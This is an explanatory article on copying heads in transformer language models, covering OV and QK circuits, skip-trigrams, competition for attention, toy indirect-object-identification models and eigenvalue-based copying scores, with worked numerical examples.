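# Copying heads in transformers: attention heads that raise the probability of tokens already in the context

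## How an attention head can copy a token

Transformers, the neural networks behind systems such as GPT-3, process text in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier places in the text to the present one. When a copying head attends to an earlier word, it makes the model more likely to output that word next. This helps prediction because texts are repetitive. A name that has come up once in a story, for example, will probably come up again.

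The basic account of these heads comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the computations inside a network. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weights of very small models and found that most heads in their one-layer models use a large share of their capacity for copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then proposed that one type of copying head might account for most of the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text.

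### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, here of about 50,000 entries. Tokenizers usually merge a space into the word that follows it, so " Ralph" with its leading space is a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph may split into "R" and "alph".

The embedding matrix W_E has one column for each token in the vocabulary, which is the vector the model starts from when it processes that token. This vector has 768 numbers in most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied. If t_j is the token at position j, written as a list of 50,000 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in the token's place, then W_E t_j is that token's column.

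The vector then passes through the layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running sum is called the residual stream, and each position in the text has its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

At the top of the model, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into 50,000 scores called logits, one for each token that could come next. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. For copying, it matters that adding d to a single token's logit multiplies that token's odds by e^d, while adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

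Since the final vector is a sum and W_U is a linear map, the logits are also a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logits as one term for each component of the network, so each head contributes directly to the score of every token. Real transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, an operation called layer normalization. Most of this operation folds into the neighbouring weights, but a positive scaling factor remains and varies with the input. Effects calculated from the weights therefore have the right sign and the right proportions to one another, but their absolute size depends on that factor.

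A model with no layers between embedding and unembedding computes only W_U W_E. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it cannot copy a word from three sentences back because it has no attention heads to move information between positions.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

Take one head at the present position n, and let x_j be the residual stream at position j. The head first compresses each x_j into a short value vector, W_V x_j, typically 64 numbers long. It then averages the value vectors using a set of attention weights A_nj, which are never negative and sum to 1 over the present and earlier positions. A last matrix, W_O, expands the average back to full size, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at n. Written in one line, with W_OV for the product W_O W_V, the output is

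h_n = Σ_j A_nj W_OV x_j

The head computes its attention weights with two other matrices, W_Q and W_K. W_Q turns the vector at the current position into a query, and W_K turns the vector at each candidate position into a key. The dot product of the query and a key is the score for that key's position, and a softmax over positions converts the scores into the weights A_nj.

A head's query and key weights form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. Its value and output weights form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. The two circuits share no weights.

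Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the two halves separately, even though they were trained together. They imagine running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns fixed. If the model has only attention layers, and ignoring layer normalization, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because the only nonlinearity was in computing the attention patterns. The remaining steps are matrix multiplications, which can be combined by multiplying the matrices together.

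### The one-layer model, multiplied out

The simplest case is a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward (MLP) layers, the blocks of neurons that ordinary transformers place after each attention layer. At position n the final residual stream holds the embedding of the present token plus the output of each head h. Multiplying by W_U gives the logits:

logits_n = W_U W_E t_n + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_nj (W_U W^h_OV W_E) t_j

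Elhage and colleagues write the same result in tensor notation, where the direct path is Id ⊗ W_U W_E and each head contributes A^h ⊗ (W_U W^h_OV W_E). The factor to the left of ⊗ acts across positions, and the factor to the right acts on the vocabulary.

The direct path runs from the current token to the output and can only express which tokens tend to follow which. The head terms contain everything the model does with earlier text. The equation is exact apart from layer normalization, which is why such a simplified model is worth studying. An ordinary transformer also has MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear function to their neurons, so its weights can't simply be multiplied together from input to output.

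The matrix in brackets is the full OV matrix, M = W_U W_OV W_E. It has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, which makes about 2.5 billion entries for one head. Large as it is, the table is easy to read. Multiplying M by t_j selects a single column, so column i of M lists what attending to token i does to the logit of every possible next token, before the attention weight scales it down. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one head in the language model GPT-2 Small, interprets the columns in the same way. (Ferrando and colleagues write vectors as rows, so in their version the effects of a token fill a row.)

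The entry in row i and column i of M is the effect of token i on its own logit. Copying means that these diagonal entries are large.

The diagonal entry has to be large compared with the rest of its column, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A column with a 4 in every row would leave all probabilities unchanged, while a 4 on the diagonal with entries near zero elsewhere would favour that token over all the others.

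A head also cannot copy every token without affecting the scores of other tokens. Everything it writes passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers, so M has rank 64 at most, and a matrix of that rank with 50,000 columns cannot have a positive diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Elhage and colleagues find that attending to a token also raises the probability of similar tokens, though by less. Because M has so many entries, they also summarize it with a score computed from its eigenvalues.

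### A worked example

Suppose the name " Ralph" occurred earlier in the text and the model is predicting the next token. If a head puts attention 0.6 on the position of " Ralph", and the diagonal entry of M for " Ralph" is 4, the head adds 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to the logit of " Ralph".

Suppose the probability of " Ralph" would be 1% without this contribution, or odds of 1 to 99. If all other logits stay the same, adding 2.4 to the logit multiplies the odds by e^2.4, or about 11. The new odds are 11 to 99, a probability of 10%.

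The effect of a given logit increase depends on the token's starting probability. An increase that takes a token from 50% to about 92% would take a token from 0.01% to only about 0.11%. A single copying head can therefore make a token the most likely prediction when the rest of the model already gives it a substantial probability, but it has little effect when that probability is very low.

The increase in the logit depends on both the attention and how strongly the OV circuit copies. With attention of 0.1 instead of 0.6, the logit rises by only 0.4 and the probability goes from 1% to about 1.5%, even if the OV circuit copies just as strongly. In a one-layer model, the contributions of repeated tokens add, so two earlier occurrences of " Ralph" with attention 0.3 each raise the logit by the same 2.4 as one occurrence with attention 0.6.

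The assumption about other logits is a simplification. The head puts its remaining 0.4 of attention on other tokens, whose columns have their own entries in the " Ralph" row. The " Ralph" column also has entries for other tokens. If one of these entries raised the logit of a close variant, also starting at 1%, by the same 2.4, " Ralph" would end up at about 9% instead of 10%.

### What counts as a copying head

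A copying head is an attention head whose OV circuit raises the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues use nearly the same criterion, but measure it in the head's output on test sequences instead of computing it from the weights. The definition concerns only what the head writes, so a head that attends to unhelpful tokens can still be a copying head.

In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small four-layer transformers on multiplication in finite groups, using letters whose meaning changes from one sequence to the next, so that a model has to work out the answers from the facts in its context. In their main model, one head does nearly all the copying. Given "kc =", it attends to the answer in an earlier "kc = f" and raises the logit of f. If that fact is missing, it attends to the answer in the reversed fact "ck = f" and raises f again, which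 is a mistake when order matters. More than 97% of the time, the head promotes the token it attends to, even when that token is the wrong answer. When the researchers inserted a false "kc = j" next to the true fact, the head's QK circuit directed attention to both answers and its OV circuit promoted both.

On problems that involve an identity element (the group's equivalent of the number 1), the same head attends to earlier facts about that element and *lowers* the element's logit. W_OV is fixed and attention weights cannot be negative, so the difference must come from the vectors the head reads. The head is in the model's last layer, where the residual stream at each position contains much more than the token's embedding. M describes exactly what a head does when it reads bare embeddings, but deeper in a network, calling a head a copying head is a claim about how it behaves on some range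 of inputs.

In models slightly larger than their toy ones, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, rather than any individual token. This information helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form. The researchers say they found it hard to define a copying matrix, and no sharp threshold separates heads that copy from heads with only a weak tendency to do so.

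### Three uses of one term

Researchers also use "copy head" and "copying" for things that do not fit this definition, so the papers are easy to misread.

This section covers copying as defined above, where a head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Ferrando and colleagues use the same definition when they list copying heads in their survey. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) use a strict version. They first selected heads that push a model towards a repeated name. They called these copying heads only after they swapped the value vectors at the position the heads read from and saw the heads' contribution shift towards the substituted name.

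Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) use "copy head" differently in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, a theory of how such a head forms during training. They mean a head that carries the identity of the previous token forward for later layers to use. This report uses the usual name, previous-token head. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes how this head differs from the one that copies a token to the output. The previous-token head takes a token's embedding and writes it in a remapped form that a head in the next layer can match against. The later head maps the embedding of the token it attends to onto that token's *output* direction, which raises the token's logit. Only the later head needs a large diagonal in M. Lavie and colleagues train a one-layer network whose correct output at each position is the previous token, which makes the distinction a little less clear, but they intend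 it as a model of the internal step.

In the loosest usage, copying means moving information of any kind, which in a sense every attention head does. In the theoretical construction of *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), every head "copies entries of the state from an earlier position", whatever those entries encode. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) is more precise and distinguishes recovering who or what an entity is from reproducing its exact name in the prompt.

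Some papers identify copy heads from attention alone. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) scores a head by how much attention the last position gives to the token that the model has to reproduce, and *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) applies the name to heads with a diagonal stripe in their attention maps. (That diagonal runs over positions in a text and is unrelated to the diagonal of M.) Both criteria examine the QK circuit but not the OV circuit. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out the same gap in attention-based searches for retrieval heads, which fetch an answer from a long text. It accepts that attention is enough when the head retrieves the literal token. For single heads, even that seems too strong as a rule, because the head in *Copy Suppression* attends strongly to particular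 tokens and lowers their logits, and an attention map would not distinguish it from a head that raises them.

The best-known copying heads are induction heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) stresses that these are ordinary attention heads, not a special piece of architecture. An induction head is a copying head because its OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. Its QK circuit distinguishes it from other copying heads by directing its attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

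## Reading the weights of one-layer models

The full OV matrix M gives the effect of attending to each token. In a one-layer model, multiplying out the QK circuit gives a second matrix, W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E, which shows when a head attends to each token. Like M, it has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row b and column a is the head's attention score from the current token b to an earlier token a, before the softmax.

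Together, the two tables describe three-token patterns called skip-trigrams. In the pattern "A ... B C", an earlier token A (the source) changes the probability that C (the output) follows the current token B (the destination). Any number of tokens can come between A and B.

Elhage and colleagues read the tables by fixing a source token and listing the destinations that attend to it most strongly and the outputs it raises most. They picked the source tokens in their printed examples for interesting behaviour, but the destinations and outputs listed for each are the top entries, apart from a few marked gaps. They also published the largest entries for several models without any selection.

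### What the largest entries contain

Most of the printed examples show copying. The OV circuit raises the probability of the source token and, less strongly, of tokens similar to it. The QK circuit attends to a source token only from tokens that could plausibly precede it. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* also describes one row of the table, in which the source token is " perfect". The top destinations are " are", " looks", " is" and " provides", and the top outputs are " perfect", " super", " absolute" and " pure". So if " perfect" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is " looks", the head makes both " perfect" and " super" more likely to come next.

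This selectivity makes the heads more useful than a rule that repeats any earlier word anywhere. After "looks", an earlier adjective is a reasonable guess, but an earlier "of" is not. The QK table roughly captures word-pair statistics, and these determine which earlier tokens the head copies.

Two of the examples come from markup languages. In LaTeX, a typesetting language, the Greek letter λ is written `\lambda`. The tokenizer does not merge the backslash with the letters after it, so the model often has to predict a command's name from a token that ends in a backslash. If "lambda" occurred earlier, a head attends from `$\` to it and raises the probability of "lambda". Similarly, in HTML, a non-breaking space is written `&nbsp;`, and a head that attends from `>&` to an earlier "nbsp" raises the probability of "nbsp".

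Copying words that the tokenizer splits requires a different pattern. Some heads partly specialize in words like "Ralph", which is one token with a leading space but becomes "R" and "alph" without one. When the current token is "R", these heads attend back to " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". This reproduces a name from the context, but the entry of M responsible is off the diagonal, in the column for " Ralph" and the row for "alph". Elhage and colleagues note that a one-layer model can imitate an induction head in this special case. One layer is enough because the fragment and its continuation are both part of a single earlier token.

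Other large entries have nothing to do with copying. An earlier "Israel" makes "nes" more likely after "K", as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. An earlier "Lloyd" makes "Catherine" more likely, probably because of the name Catherine Lloyd Burns. The first pattern would puzzle a reader who had never heard of the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing such patterns into a search engine to see how it completes them.

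A few heads attend mainly by position, so the token tables contain little information about them. One such head attends to either the current token or the one before it. It can do this because the model also uses a vector for each position when it computes queries and keys. If these position vectors are sinusoidal, moving one position along the text rotates the vector, so a QK circuit that applies the right rotation can match each position with the one before it.

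### Every destination gets the same column

The two tables share only the source token. Elhage and colleagues compare a head to a function of three tokens that has to split into two factors:

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c)

Here a is the source token, b is the destination token and c is the output token. The first factor is the attention from b to a, and the second is the entry of M in column a and row c, so neither factor depends on both b and c.

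Suppose a head uses an earlier "keep" to predict both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". To do so, it has to attend to "keep" from "in" and from "at", and the column for "keep" must have positive entries for both "mind" and "bay". It then also raises "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". With made-up entries of 4 for "mind" and 2 for "bay", the contributions to the logits would be:

| Present token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
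|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| "at" | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The ratio between the last two columns is 2 to 1 in both rows, and no choice of attention can change it. After "at", this head favours the wrong word. Elhage and colleagues call such cases skip-trigram bugs and report seeing them often. They think the model probably still benefits overall, since it gets two useful patterns along with two unhelpful ones. The direct path from the current token to the output can partly correct the error, because it can learn that "bay" follows "at" more often than "mind" does.

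For a copying head, this means that the present token controls how strongly the head copies an earlier token, but not which tokens that copying raises or in what proportions. If attending to " perfect" raises " perfect" twice as much as " super", it does so whether the present token is "is" or "looks". This can cause errors with the split names. A head that used the same column to raise " Ralph" after ordinary words and "alph" after "R" would also wrongly raise "alph" after ordinary words. A model could avoid this by using different heads for the two cases, which is consistent with the partial specialization that Elhage and colleagues observed.

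The same restriction appears in a more general theory of attention. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, treat tokens as entities that affect one another in pairs. The total effect on token i is a sum over the other tokens j of a strength f(i, j) times a vector w_j that depends only on j. They prove that one layer of linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, can represent every such function exactly if the embedding has as many dimensions as there are distinct tokens, and that fewer dimensions do not suffice in general. Language models have far fewer dimensions than distinct tokens, so they can only approximate most of these functions. For effects that depend on three or more tokens at once, Ustaomeroglu and Qu propose a different module, HyperAttention.

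Several ordinary heads can also overcome this limit together. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer models on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred unusually often. These skip-trigrams shared a source token but needed different outputs for different destinations, which a single head cannot produce without errors. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads. The researchers concluded that studying one head in isolation can be misleading.

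At first they did not know what algorithm the models had learned. Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked it out for a model with two heads. For example, suppose that after an earlier 0, the token 1 should lead to 4 and the token 2 should lead to 5. The first head always attends to the current token and raises the output that would be right if a 0 had occurred, which is 4 after 1 and 5 after 2. If there is a 0, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, the second head attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the first head's output, cancelling it. Two heads can store many such skip-trigrams this way without error, although trained models divide the work less neatly.

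In this solution, the 0 has no direct effect on the logits, because its column in M is empty for the second head and the first head never attends to it. It affects them only by drawing the second head's attention away from the present token.

### Competition for attention

Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer attention-only models as a bigram model combined with several skip-trigram models, and they write that one can simply read the skip-trigrams off the matrices. Taken as a mathematical claim, this is false, because the softmax makes the attention on one token depend on all the others. Leaving position aside, let s(b, a) be the score in the QK table. The amount that one occurrence of a adds to the logit of c is then

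M_ca · e^s(b,a) / Σ_k e^s(b,t_k)

where the sum runs over every token t_k up to and including the present one. The weights fix M_ca and the numerator, but the denominator depends on the text.

The size of a copying effect can therefore vary a lot. In the earlier example, a head puts attention 0.6 on " Ralph" and adds 2.4 to its logit. Suppose the exponentiated score of " Ralph" is 6 and those of all the other tokens add up to 4. If the text also contains a token with an exponentiated score of 30, the attention on " Ralph" falls to 6/40, or 0.15, and the head adds only 0.6. Repeating a token also has less effect than a simple sum would suggest. If the extra token is instead a second " Ralph" with the same score of 6, the total attention on the name is 12/16, or 0.75, and the head adds 3.0 rather than 4.8.

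Competition also lets a one-layer model compute things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. Suppose a language has only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and a model must predict the last letter from the first three. The third letter is always Q, and knowing only one of the first two letters leaves T and F equally likely. Suppose also that A, B, C and D contribute fixed amounts a, b, c and d in favour of T. The first and last strings require a + c and b + d to be positive, so the sum of all four amounts must be positive. The middle two require a + d and b + c to be negative, so the same sum must also be negative, which is impossible. Adding a constant preference for T or F after Q does not help, because it changes both sums equally.

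Two attention heads can solve the task. If B is present, the first head attends almost entirely to B and writes nothing, because B has no output of its own in that head. Otherwise it attends to C or D, and raises the probability of T for C and of F for D. The second head writes nothing if A is present, for the same reason, and otherwise raises the probability of F for C and of T for D, so each head is inactive in half of the cases.

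A search of the OV table for large effects would miss B, even though B determines whether the first head does anything. Real models could use the same mechanism. A head that raises the probability of related nouns in news articles might do nothing in computer code because it attends to Python keywords, which produce no output from the head. Its skip-trigrams would look just as strong in the tables, and a reader would have to know which tokens tend to occur together to see that they have no effect in code.

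Olah, a co-author of the framework paper, replied that the example was clarifying and admitted not having realized that competition could produce this behaviour. Olah still defended skip-trigrams as the natural unit for describing a one-layer model and compared them to proteins. It is useful to know that one protein tends to bind to another, even though a third that binds more strongly can block it. In the same way, the QK table gives one token's tendency to attend to another, even though other tokens in the context can draw more of the attention. The framework paper had already mentioned in a footnote that attention depends on all the possible source tokens, but it made no further use of this.

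The reply drops the strict equivalence but keeps the vocabulary, which seems right for copying. Attention weights are never negative, so competition for attention can shrink the contribution of a positive diagonal entry almost to zero but cannot make it negative. The tables are therefore a reliable guide to what a head copies, though a weaker guide to when it does so.

### Choosing between two names

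A copying head raises the probability of the tokens it attends to, but a model often has to choose between several candidates. The indirect object identification task is a standard test of this choice. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Both names are in the context, but John occurs twice, so a model that favoured repeated words would wrongly predict "John". GPT-2 Small solves the task with a chain of different heads that ends in name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output.

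Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, asked how simple a model can be and still do the task. The study reduces each sentence to a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and an end marker. The model must then give the name that appeared only once, so "John Mary Mary" should lead to John and "John Mary John" to Mary. With six names, there are 60 possible sequences. The models have an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLP layers or layer normalization.

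A model with no attention layer gives each of the six names a probability of about 17%. A model with one attention head gives about 50% to each of the two names in the sequence. The head's full OV matrix has the form expected of a copying head, in which each name raises its own logit a lot and slightly lowers the other names' logits. The head attends about equally to the first two names, so it copies both.

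More training would not help, because a single copying head cannot solve this task. In a one-layer model, the attention score of an earlier position depends only on the token there, its position and the present token, which here is always the end marker. The first two names therefore have the same scores in "John Mary Mary" as in "John Mary John". Because the head raises the probability of the names it attends to, changing the third name from Mary to John can only make John more likely relative to Mary, but the correct answer changes from John to Mary. A head that *lowered* the probability of the names it attended to would change their relative probabilities in the right direction, but it would leave the four absent names more likely than either.

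With two heads and the same total number of parameters, the model reaches perfect accuracy. (Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so there were no unseen ones to test it on.) Adhikari compared each head's output with the directions for the correct and the incorrect name. The first head's output was closest to their sum, and the second head's output was closest to the correct name minus the incorrect one. Adding the two cancels the incorrect name and doubles the correct one:

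(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

The real outputs are less tidy, and the second head's output also points partly towards the correct name and towards the sum. The first head attends to the first two names by position. When Adhikari replaced all the name embeddings with their average, so the model couldn't tell names apart, the first head's attention pattern hardly changed.

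The second head is harder to explain. Adhikari reports that it attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not repeated. But as with the single head, the third name does not affect how the head divides its attention between the first two, so this cannot fully describe what the head does on any one pair of names. The reported pattern can arise only as an average over many pairs.

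A simpler explanation of why two heads are enough does not need this kind of selection. One head copies the first two names, and the other attends to the third name and lowers its logit. In "John Mary John", the heads raise John's logit once and lower it once, only raise Mary's, and leave the absent names unchanged, so Mary's logit is the highest. This takes two heads because a head with only one OV circuit cannot raise a name's logit from one position and lower it from another.

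The solution just described is a sum of contributions from single earlier tokens, each at a known position, so Adhikari's claim that the task is beyond skip-trigram models holds only for skip-trigrams that ignore position. When Adhikari trained the two-head model without position information, accuracy fell to about 70%. The sequences are also very rigid, and the study leaves open how long or varied they could become before two heads were no longer enough.

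### What the tables leave out

The diagonal of M shows how a head would change a token's logit if it attended to that token. In a one-layer model, this describes the computation on any text. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah describes the OV circuit of a copying head as turning "seeing X" into "saying X", where X may be any feature the model represents. Token embeddings and unembeddings are convenient stand-ins for the "seeing" and "saying" features, especially in small models.

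Single entries are easy to misread, even in a one-layer model. Adding the same amount to every score in a row of the QK table would not change the attention, so a score of 5 for one present token is not comparable with a score of 5 for another. A head may also have a zero where one expects a large entry because another head already has that effect. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of these models to that of someone who has a large database and knows how to query it. Nothing about the algorithm is mysterious any more, but the model has billions of entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind.

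A more serious limitation is that the weights don't show how often a pattern matters. Elhage and colleagues write that heads spend an enormous fraction of their capacity on copying, and they count 10 of the 12 heads in one model as copying heads, but both claims describe the weights. A modest entry may matter more often than a large one if the large entry's tokens rarely occur in the same text. Measuring how often a pattern matters requires running the model on real text.

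Studying a model on a narrow sample of text can mislead. Olah recalls studying how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He found clear patterns, but on the full range of training text, all the components that had seemed to matter turned out to do other things, often as their main function. Reading the weights avoids this problem, but it doesn't distinguish useful skip-trigrams from bugs. Olah points out that "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... in bay" are equally valid entries, and that only someone who knows English would call the second a mistake. Elhage and colleagues left open how much such mistakes add to a model's prediction error. That depends on how often an earlier "keep" comes before "in" or "at" in the text, and on how much the other heads and the direct path compensate for the mistakes.

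## Statistics that test whether a weight matrix copies

The full OV matrix of even one head is too large to check for copying by eye, so Elhage and colleagues wanted a number to summarize it. They thought copying was unusually well suited to this, because a copying matrix maps a vector to itself, and eigendecomposition finds the vectors that a matrix maps to multiples of themselves.

### Eigenvectors as groups of tokens

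Multiplying a vector by a matrix M usually changes the vector's length and direction. An eigenvector of M is a nonzero vector v that stays on the same line, so Mv = λv for some number λ, called the eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 2 doubles the vector, −1 reverses it, and 0 turns it into the zero vector.

This is meaningful for the full OV matrix because its input and output both have one entry per vocabulary token, in the same order. Each input entry is a token's weight, and each output entry is the change in that token's logit.

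With a vocabulary of two tokens, " cat" and " dog", a head that raises the attended token's logit by 3 and the other token's by 1 has the matrix [[3, 1], [1, 3]]. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), which represents the two tokens together and has eigenvalue 4, and (1, −1), which represents the difference between them and has eigenvalue 2. Because the second eigenvalue is positive, moving some attention from " dog" to " cat" raises the " cat" logit and lowers the " dog" logit.

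In a real vocabulary, an eigenvector is a weighted combination of thousands of tokens. Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of it very roughly as a set, such as all plural words, all tokens that start with a given letter, or the different capitalizations of one word. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to tokens in the set raises the logits of those same tokens. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries and so represent two opposed sets, such as male and female words. Attending to one set then raises its own logits and lowers those of the other.

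### The eigenvalue score

To get one number for each head, Elhage and colleagues combined all its eigenvalues. The documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models, gives their score as

score = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The score is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive real numbers, −1 if they are all negative, and 0 if they sum to zero.

Eigenvalues can be complex numbers, which appear when a matrix rotates some vectors. In a matrix of real numbers, they come in pairs a + bi and a − bi. The imaginary parts cancel in the sum but still count towards the absolute values, so rotation pulls the score towards 0. Adhikari applied the score to the tiny models trained on pairs of names, where one head's QK matrix has the main eigenvalues −5.2, 2.3 + 1.6i and 2.3 − 1.6i. They add up to −0.6, and their absolute values to 5.2 + 2.8 + 2.8 = 10.8, so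 the score is about −0.06.

Adhikari calls this number the fraction of positive eigenvalues, which is slightly wrong because large eigenvalues count for more. A matrix with eigenvalues 9 and −1 scores 0.8, though only half its eigenvalues are positive.

Random matrices provide a baseline for the score. Elhage and colleagues compare untrained heads to Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. The eigenvalues of these matrices are as likely to be negative as positive, and many are complex. The theory of Ginibre matrices doesn't strictly apply to an OV circuit, which is a product of several matrices, but the eigenvalues of their randomly initialized heads seemed to follow the same distribution.

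Small random matrices can still score far from 0. An example in the TransformerLens documentation has only two nonzero eigenvalues, −6.29 and 2.31, which gives a score of −0.46. With more eigenvalues, random variation averages out. For a 64-by-64 Ginibre matrix, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so even a score of 0.2 would be very unlikely by chance.

Elhage and colleagues examined a one-layer model and found that many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. From a histogram of the scores, they concluded that 10 of the 12 heads were "significantly copying", which matched their impression from reading the largest entries. The comparison with random matrices makes it very hard to attribute this result to chance. But random matrices are untrained, so the comparison doesn't show what score a trained head would get if it did something other than copying.

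Strongly negative eigenvalues can also help identify what a head does. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) used the score to identify negative copying heads in the second layer of a small model that predicts sequences of vectors. These heads attend to vectors similar to the current one and subtract them. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads with large negative eigenvalues in W_OV that attend mainly to the current token. They suspect these heads free space in the residual stream by writing the negative of what they read.

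### A 64-by-64 matrix is enough

Finding the eigenvalues of a 50,000-by-50,000 matrix directly would be very slow. It is also unnecessary, because everything a head writes passes through its 64-number value vector.

Let A = W_U W_O, which has 50,000 rows and 64 columns, and let B = W_V W_E, which has 64 rows and 50,000 columns. The full OV matrix is M = AB. The matrix BA is only 64 by 64 but has the same nonzero eigenvalues as M.

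The proof takes two lines. Suppose ABv = λv, with λ not zero, and let w = Bv. Then

BAw = B(ABv) = B(λv) = λw

so λ is also an eigenvalue of BA. The vector w can't be zero, because then λv = Aw would be zero as well. The same argument works in the other direction. All the remaining eigenvalues of M are zero and add nothing to either sum in the score.

The small matrix converts a value vector into logits, uses those logits as weights in a mixture of tokens, and computes the value vector of that mixture. If the head copies, the result should be roughly the original vector. The TransformerLens documentation uses the small matrix as a shortcut to score all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small in a few seconds.

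Swapping the order of two matrices in a product, from AB to BA, preserves the nonzero eigenvalues and the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. But it can change the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If A is the column (1, 0) and B is the row (0, 1), then AB has a norm of 1, while BA is the number 0. Elhage and colleagues published a correction because their software mistakenly used the swap when computing this norm. The bug distorted a diagram of how heads in a two-layer model feed into one another, but it didn't affect the copying scores.

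TransformerLens can also compute the score from W_OV alone, without the embedding and unembedding. This version measures whether a head writes to the same directions in the residual stream that it reads from. Across the heads of GPT-2 Small, the two scores are highly but not perfectly correlated, and the documentation doesn't explain the outliers. One would expect some disagreement, because a head can pass information on unchanged for later layers to use without raising any token's logit, and a head that raises the attended token's logit may have to read from one direction and write to another. The version with the embeddings is the relevant one for copying heads as defined here.

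### The diagonal, the trace and the top-ranked token

Elhage and colleagues also considered simpler tests. One checks whether the diagonal entries of M are positive, as most were in their model. Another counts how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. A looser version counts how often its own logit is among the k most raised, so that variants with a different capitalization or a leading space can rank above it.

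The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, always equals the sum of its eigenvalues, so the eigenvalue score has the same sign as the trace. Dividing the trace by 50,000, the number of diagonal entries, gives the average effect of a token on its own logit. If the eigenvalues are positive, tokens raise their own logits on average, which is what Elhage and colleagues mean by "copying on average".

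The trace weights every token in the vocabulary equally, regardless of how often it appears in text. In GPT-2, the rare token " RandomRedditor" counts as much as " the". A head could therefore copy a few hundred common words very well and still have an unremarkable trace if it had no consistent effect on the rest of the vocabulary.

The trace also depends on the scale of the weights, so a larger trace may just mean a larger matrix. Dividing by the sum of the absolute eigenvalues removes this dependence. (*ReDeEP* (2024) estimates copying from the trace to avoid the cost of computing eigenvalues, although the 64-by-64 shortcut already makes them cheap.)

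### Four matrices on which the tests disagree

The two-token examples in the table below show how each test can go wrong. Each matrix is written row by row, so its first column contains the effects of attending to token 1. The eigenvalues of a 2-by-2 matrix [[a, b], [c, d]] are the two numbers whose sum is a + d and whose product is ad − bc.

| Matrix | Eigenvalues | Score | Diagonal | Trace | Tokens that raise themselves most |
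|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[−1, −4], [2, 5]] | 1 and 3 | 1 | −1, 5 | 4 | 1 of 2 |
| [[1, 3], [3, 1]] | 4 and −2 | 0.33 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 of 2 |
| [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | 2 and 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | tied |
| [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |

The first matrix has a perfect eigenvalue score, but the head makes token 2 more likely whichever token it attends to. Attending to token 1 lowers token 1's logit by 1 and raises token 2's by 2. Attending to token 2 lowers token 1's logit by 4 and raises token 2's by 5.

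This can happen because the eigenvectors, (2, −1) and (1, −1), point in nearly the same direction. Token 1 is the vector (1, 0), which is the first eigenvector minus the second. The matrix leaves the first eigenvector unchanged and triples the second, which gives (2, −1) − (3, −3) = (−1, 2). Both eigenvalues are positive, but the subtracted part grows more. If the eigenvectors were at right angles, positive eigenvalues would guarantee a positive diagonal. Elhage and colleagues point out that the eigenvectors of an OV matrix need not be at right angles, and they warn that some matrices with only positive eigenvalues lower the logits of certain tokens when the head attends to them.

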